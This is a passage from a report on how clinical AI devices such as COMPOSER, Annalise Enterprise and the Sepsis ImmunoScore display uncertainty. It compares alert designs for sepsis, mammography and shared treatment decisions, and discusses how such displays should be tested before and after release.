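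The researchers credit the check with reducing false alarms by 77 to 85% compared with simpler models. In a second hospital's emergency department, false alarms per patient-hour fell by 78% compared with an ordinary neural network. But the positive predictive value barely changed (13.4% against 13.0%), which suggests that true alarms fell nearly as much. Some of the lost true alarms may have been repeats for the same patient, so the fall doesn't show that the system missed more people. COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the ordinary network, so the check may not account for the whole reduction in false alarms.

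Alerts were rare once COMPOSER was in use. Boussina and colleagues counted about 235 a month in the two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a physician immediately in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering, and these responses held steady over five months. This is good evidence that nurses did not develop early alert fatigue, and the rarity of alerts is a likely reason. However, COMPOSER raised no alert for indeterminate cases, so a nurse who relied on the alerts could not tell those cases from ones with low scores.

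The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for the season, earlier trends and differences between patients estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

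More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model. Before the launch, 10.3% of patients had died, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. This is plausible because the five months after the launch included winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but no hospital without COMPOSER was available over the same months to check it. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

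The definition of sepsis may also have made the system look more effective than it was. The researchers counted patients as septic only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts more cultures and antibiotics could bring milder cases into the count, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The number of patients who met the definition rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. But patients' organ function and lactate at the onset of sepsis were about the same before and after, which suggests that any such effect was small.

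Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 patients, the study can't show which part was responsible. The score, the familiarity check, the list of reasons and the alert all went live on the same day, after months of staff training. The reasons may have persuaded nurses to call a physician, or the alert might have worked just as well without them. The familiarity check may have helped by keeping alerts rare, or most of the benefit may have come from training nurses to think about sepsis. To separate these effects, hospitals would have to randomly assign patients or shifts to versions of the system with one part missing.

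Brown and colleagues propose a trial of hidden predictions in which clinicians would see all, some or none of the predictions. A trial of a system like COMPOSER should also count missed cases among the patients the system labels indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest another use for those labels that doesn't require clinicians to interpret them. If the share of indeterminate cases rises from one month to the next, the hospital's patients or records have probably changed, and the developers can retrain the model.

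## Which way of flagging uncertainty suits which clinical task?

A device can handle an uncertain prediction in six broad ways. It can withhold the score (as it might for the man with the fever), show the score alone, add an interval, name the main cause of the uncertainty, keep the details behind a link, or interrupt the physician. The last column of the table rates the evidence that each option improves clinicians' decisions, not the evidence that they like or understand it.

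| Option, and what the man's screen might show | What it conveys | Time cost | Chief risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only: "40%" | The estimated risk | Seconds | Over-reliance when the score looks certain but is wrong | Moderate: many experiments, mostly with written cases or images |
| Interval always shown: "40% (25 to 55%)" | How much the estimate would vary with other training data | Seconds, plus training | Misreading a wide interval or trusting a narrow one too much | Weak: studies of comprehension and preference |
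| Category and main cause: "Uncertain: no lactate result" | How doubtful the estimate is, and sometimes what to do about it | Seconds, or as long as a test takes | Naming the wrong cause | Weak: one trial of a traffic light that gave no cause |
| Detail on request: "40% (why?)" | As much as the clinician chooses to open | None, or several minutes | The clinicians who need the detail don't open it | Weak: one study of 16 clinicians |
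| Interruptive alert: a message she has to answer | That someone should act now | An interruption for every alert | Alert fatigue | Mixed: many studies, nearly all of alerts about high risk |
| Abstention with referral: "Not scored: assess the patient yourself" | That the device can't help | A full assessment by a clinician | Reading the missing score as "no sepsis" | Moderate: one randomised experiment with written cases and one before-and-after study |

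Detail can be put behind a link so that clinicians who don't want it lose no time. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested this approach with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Their system, AICare, charts a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the main risk factors, and lets the clinician open the trend behind each one. Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare than without it, but they were no more accurate, so the added confidence would help only those who were too unsure to begin with.

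Junior clinicians opened less of the data than senior clinicians, who explored it more actively and took slightly longer. If this is true more widely, junior clinicians would be the least likely to see a warning behind a link, even though wrong advice seems to mislead them most. Designers should therefore keep anything that might change the decision on the first screen and use the link for supporting detail.

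### What two marketed devices show

Annalise Enterprise analyses chest X-rays and brain scans, and can report 124 findings on a chest X-ray. Annalise.ai's *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) describes a "confidence bar" that shows the model's score for a finding, a 95% confidence interval around that score, and the threshold the score must pass. If the whole interval is above the threshold, the user should read the finding as "most likely present". If the lower end of the interval is below the threshold, the finding "may be present".

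This looks like the display Tolias had in mind, but the guide defines the interval as "a fixed number" added to or subtracted from the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is 5 and the threshold is 50. Scores from 50 to 55 then count as lower confidence and scores above 55 as higher confidence, so a second mark on the bar at 55 would give the radiologist the same information. An unusual patient and a typical patient who both score 70 get the same interval. The guide also says that the interval indicates the probability of a false positive, which a confidence interval does not measure.

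The bar also shows uncertainty only for findings that pass the threshold, because the viewer doesn't list the others. With the same invented numbers, a finding that scores 51 is shown as doubtful, but one that scores 49 isn't shown, and if there are no other findings the screen reads "No AI findings detected". Radiologists can therefore see which findings may be false alarms, but not which ones the device nearly reported. Each hospital sets its own thresholds, so the same scan could produce a doubtful finding at one hospital and none at another.

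More recent instructions are vaguer. *Introduction to CXR* (2026), a guide from Annalise's maker, Harrison.ai, says the bar "provides a human element to the AI output" and can inform the user's judgement.

Doctors may still like such a bar. *Design Cycle*, a conference poster by the developers of a similar display, quotes an emergency doctor who, when unsure, valued seeing that the AI's result was uncertain too. *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study comparing three displays of Annalise's chest X-ray results: text alone, text with a confidence score, and text with a score and a coloured overlay on the image. It recommends choosing between displays by how well users perform with them, not only by which one they prefer.

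The American versions of the product do less. Nuance's *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage* (2024) lists an FDA-cleared product that helps hospitals prioritise chest X-rays that show any of a few urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung. According to an FDA summary, the brain-scan version only provides notifications and is not intended to direct attention to any part of the image.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore shows a category and the measurements that contributed to it instead of an interval. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, includes an example screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the "Very High" category. Below the score, separate lists show the measurements that raised the risk (including a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77), those that lowered it, and those that were unavailable (in this case albumin).

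The table shows how many patients in each category had sepsis when the manufacturer tested the device at three hospitals.

| Category | Score | Interpretation | Patients | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | Sepsis possible | 157 | 12.7% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | Sepsis likely | 276 | 36.6% |
| Very High | 87.2 to 100 | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 69.7% |

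The categories separate patients well, but the wording for the "High" category, "sepsis likely", is misleading because nearly two-thirds of the patients in that category didn't have sepsis. The right wording also depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital. A "High" result roughly doubles the odds of sepsis. About 22% of the patients in this test had sepsis, but if the share were 35%, as in the larger study by Watson and colleagues, about 53% of patients in the "High" category would have it, and "sepsis likely" would be fair.

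The score is also easy to misread. FDA states in its limitations for the device that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, though Watson and colleagues describe the score as a probability. A physician who treats patients when their risk of sepsis exceeds 30% therefore can't apply that threshold to the score.

The screen doesn't show how much measurement errors in the inputs could change a patient's score, although the manufacturer has already estimated this by simulating plausible errors 1,000 times for each patient. For patients with average scores between 12.5 and 17.5, the typical standard deviation was 4 points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a patient whose score should be 15 would fall into the "Low" category about a quarter of the time. A small note beside scores near a boundary would let the physician know this.

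The device handles missing data better. It needs 12 of its 22 inputs and estimates any of the other ten, including lactate, that are missing. While it waits for required values, the screen lists the tests that nobody has ordered and the results that haven't arrived. If a required value is still missing after three and a half hours, the device abstains, and the screen shows "No Result" and names the missing test so that someone can fix the problem. The reasons it gives for the score are less reliable, because the software estimates them by random sampling and uses the same random numbers each time, which hides any variation.

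### One emergency department, three designs

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and the sepsis tool raises 135 alerts, 40 of them true. Suppose the tool is uncertain about 100 of the patients, ten of whom have sepsis. Forty of these 100, including six with sepsis, already trigger alerts because their estimated risk is high. These numbers and the response rates below are invented.

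- Design A alerts staff to every high-risk patient and ignores uncertainty.
- Design B also alerts them to the other 60 uncertain patients.
- Design C puts all 100 uncertain patients on a review list and raises alerts only for the remaining high-risk patients.

Hospitals already use such lists. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, gives the example of PARADE, which ranks patients at risk of harm from their medicines so that pharmacists can see the most urgent first.

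| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 135 | 195 | 95 |
| True alerts | 40 | 44 | 34 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 23% | 36% |
| Share of alerts staff act on | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Septic patients treated after an alert | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Septic patients on the review list | None | None | 10 |

Design B finds four more patients with sepsis than Design A but leads to treatment for two fewer, because staff respond to a smaller share of the alerts. B would need a response rate above 54.5% (24 out of 44) to do better than A. The problem is its 60 extra alerts, because only four of them (about 7%) are true, barely more than the 5% of all patients who have sepsis.

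B would be harmless if staff could ignore the extra alerts without ignoring any of the others. They would still treat 24 patients from the original alerts, and anyone they found among the other 60 would be a gain. Staff might manage this if uncertainty alerts looked quite different from sepsis alerts, but then a passive flag would do the same job without interrupting anyone.

Under design C, staff treat 22 patients after alerts, plus any they find on the list. If they find two of the ten when they review it, they treat slightly more patients than under A (24.1 against 24). If moving patients to the list didn't improve the response to the remaining alerts, and staff still acted on 60% of them, they would have to find four to treat more patients than under A.

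The results also depend on how often staff respond to alerts. A response rate of 60% is close to the rate with COMPOSER, where nurses notified a physician after about 55% of alerts. If staff instead responded to alerts about as often as the alerts proved true, Design A would reach 12 septic patients, C would reach 12 before anyone opened the list, and B would reach 10, again the fewest.

None of the designs helps the six patients with sepsis whom the tool confidently rates as low risk. A better model or an independent check would have to find them.

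### What 100 reviews cost

If acting on an alert takes 15 minutes and reviewing a patient on the list takes five, staff under Design A spend about 20 hours acting on 81 alerts. Under Design C, they spend about 15.5 hours on alerts and more than eight on the list, for a total of nearly 24.

Design C should be compared with A given the same extra time. In three and a half hours, staff using A could act on 14 more alerts, about four of them true, and would then reach 28 patients with sepsis. To match that, staff using C would have to find about six of the ten on its list, rather than the two they would need if A were given no extra time.

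However, extra time would help A only if staff skip alerts because they are too busy. If they skip them because most are false, they may keep doing so even with more time, and a review that finds two or three patients is enough to justify C. A hospital should therefore find out why its staff skip alerts before it sets up a list.

Design C also delays some treatment. Six of the ten septic patients on its list would have triggered an immediate alert under Design A. If a nurse checks the list every four hours, patients on it wait an average of two hours for review. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that deaths from sepsis rise by about 8% with each hour of delay.

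A safer version would keep all 135 alerts and list only the other 60 uncertain patients. No high-risk patient would have to wait, but staff would spend five hours reviewing the list and could find at most four people with sepsis. In that time, they could act on 20 more alerts, about six of which would be true.

### Emergency sepsis

The sepsis physician has little time, and missing a case can be fatal. If she already suspects sepsis, she can order a test such as the ImmunoScore. She is waiting for the result, so the device doesn't need to interrupt her. A risk category with a short list of reasons and missing values suits her because she can read it in a few seconds. But FDA authorised the ImmunoScore only for patients for whom a clinician has ordered a blood culture on suspicion of sepsis, so physicians can't rely on it to catch cases that nobody suspects.

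For that patient, the device has to alert someone, but clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often named sepsis alerts as unhelpful and rarely found them accurate or learned anything new from them. The evidence that these alerts help is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, covers 22 studies with 19,580 patients, but only one was a randomised trial.

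Design A, with alerts for high risk only, is probably the most defensible starting point. When someone can fix the cause of the uncertainty, the screen should name the cause and the remedy, as in "No lactate result: order one". When the patient is unlike the patients in the training data, the device should replace the score with an instruction to assess the patient without it. The interval can stay off the screen, although the software could use it to determine whether to recommend a test. A review list makes sense only in a department that can assign someone to check it at least hourly.

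### Screening mammography

In screening, a radiologist reads many scans in a session, nearly all of them normal, and nobody has to act within the hour. For each scan, she decides only whether to call the woman back for more tests. A confidence interval around each score would add reading time to every scan and rarely change that decision.

Referring uncertain scans adds little work where two radiologists already read every scan, as in the German programme. The device can leave these scans unmarked, and the radiologists read them as usual. Interruptive alerts are best reserved for cases where the model's confidence is high and the radiologist has just disagreed with it, as with the safety net in the Vara viewer.

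A hospital might also use the model's confidence to decide how many radiologists read each scan. In the German study, the model tagged about 59% of scans as normal. If one radiologist read these and two read the rest, readings per 1,000 scans would fall from 2,000 to about 1,400, a drop of about 30%. But no second radiologist would check the scans the model was confident about, where its errors are hardest to notice. The single reader might also be less careful if she knew the model had tagged a scan as normal. Before adopting this approach, a screening programme would need to know how many cancers it would miss, and the safest way to find out is a randomised trial.

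A radiologist looking for abnormalities on an image needs the location of a suspected finding more than the reasons it was flagged. A mark on the image shows her where to look, and she can judge the region in seconds. Heat maps often mark the wrong place, so the developer should test how often the marked region contains the abnormality before adding a heat map to the device.

### A treatment choice shared with the patient

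An interval is most useful when there is time to discuss it and the right choice depends on what the patient wants. Suppose a woman has had surgery for breast cancer and is deciding with her oncologist whether to have chemotherapy. A model puts her risk of recurrence at 12% without it, with an interval from 6 to 21%, and chemotherapy cuts the risk by a third. (These figures are invented.)

| | Recurrence without chemotherapy | Recurrence with chemotherapy | Women who benefit |
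|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 6 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Estimate | 12 in 100 | 8 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| High end of the interval | 21 in 100 | 14 in 100 | 7 in 100 |

If the patient would accept chemotherapy for a benefit of 1 in 100, or would refuse it for anything less than 10 in 100, the interval makes no difference to her decision. If she wants a benefit of at least 3 in 100, the interval matters, and she might reasonably ask for another test before deciding. Her threshold isn't known in advance, so the device should let the oncologist display the interval when it would help the discussion.

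The first screen could show the estimate as a number of women out of 100, with links to the confidence interval, the reasons for the estimate and a description of the patients whose data were used to develop the model. The device should not interrupt this conversation with an alert. If the woman is unlike those patients, for example because she is pregnant, the device should withhold the estimate. Withholding it is less harmful here than in the emergency department because she can usually wait for a specialist's opinion.

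An interval based on the training data won't cover everything the woman might want to know. In *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) review software that interprets genetic changes in tumours. They point out that much of the uncertainty comes from the medical evidence itself, because few studies cover rare changes and databases sometimes disagree about what a change means. Even so, a language model may explain its recommendation convincingly. They call for explanations that clinicians can trace to the supporting studies. For this choice, "based on two small studies that disagree" may be a better warning than any interval.

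No direct evidence supports this design for shared decisions. AICare is the closest tested system, but its study measured how clinicians assessed risk, not how they and their patients chose a treatment.

### What to measure before release

Before releasing a device, the manufacturer should test each display it is considering by giving clinicians both correct and incorrect advice, and report separately how often they follow each. The test should also record how long each case takes, since a display that improves decisions in a quiet room may be too slow for a busy department.

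Such a test has to be fairly large. Suppose clinicians follow wrong advice 40% of the time, and the manufacturer hopes a new display will reduce this to 30%. The test needs about 350 responses to wrong advice for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if the same clinicians give several responses each. If the device is wrong in one case in ten, this means about 3,500 cases per display.

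Researchers usually add extra errors when they test ways of displaying uncertainty, but clinicians may be more suspicious when half of the advice is wrong. A manufacturer could use extra errors to choose between displays, then test the best one with the device's own errors at their normal rate.

FDA already requires some of this for sepsis software. Its order for the ImmunoScore requires the manufacturer to show that users can operate the device and interpret its results correctly, to report performance by site and demographic group, and to test what happens when inputs are missing or slightly wrong. But a clinician can interpret a wrong result correctly and still follow it, so testing interpretation can't replace testing how clinicians rely on the device.

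### What to measure after release

Once the device is in use, the hospital should count alerts per shift, because that is how staff experience them. If the 1,000 patients arrive over ten days with three shifts a day, Design A produces 4.5 alerts per shift, Design B produces 6.5, and Design C produces about three, plus three patients to review. The hospital should track responses to true and false alerts separately, since only a falling response to true alerts suggests fatigue.

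Missed cases are harder to count, because clinicians may not have tested the patients for whom the device raised no alert. A hospital can ask physicians to review a sample of these patients' records without seeing the score. In the example, ten of the 865 patients without an alert have sepsis, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about one missed case. The hospital would learn more by also sampling heavily from patients the device marked as uncertain or left unscored, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates the overall rate of missed cases.

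It should report all of these results by patient group, including the share of patients for whom the device gave no score. This takes time for small groups, because a hospital needs around 60 patients with sepsis from each group to estimate the device's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. If a group makes up a tenth of all patients and 5% of its members have sepsis, finding 60 cases will take about 12,000 patients, or four months at 100 patients a day. Finding enough cases in a rarer group could take years, so hospitals would have to pool their data.

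FDA's order also requires the ImmunoScore's manufacturer to monitor performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have a procedure for telling users how well the device currently performs. The manufacturer could use that procedure to issue warnings such as "At this hospital, 3 in 10 alerts were true last month", which would help a nurse judge an alert without a new calculation for each patient.

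### How few devices have outcome evidence

Even good results on all these measures wouldn't show that patients live longer or recover better, and researchers have rarely tested whether they do. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

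| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials. Nine of the trials reported results by patient subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for patients' health.

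The true number of tested devices is probably higher than three. The researchers found trial registrations through links in FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a hospital started after the device was authorised. They also didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if the true number were 40 times higher, fewer than one device in ten would have outcome evidence. An earlier survey, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and also found few randomised trials, with reports for only six devices.

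Hospitals could help fill this gap, because a display is easier to vary than a drug. A hospital that already uses a sepsis tool could randomly assign wards or weeks to Design A or Design C and compare deaths, time to antibiotics and unnecessary treatment. Detecting a difference in deaths would take many hospitals, because the two designs in the example differ by only a few treated patients per 1,000, and most of those would have survived under either.
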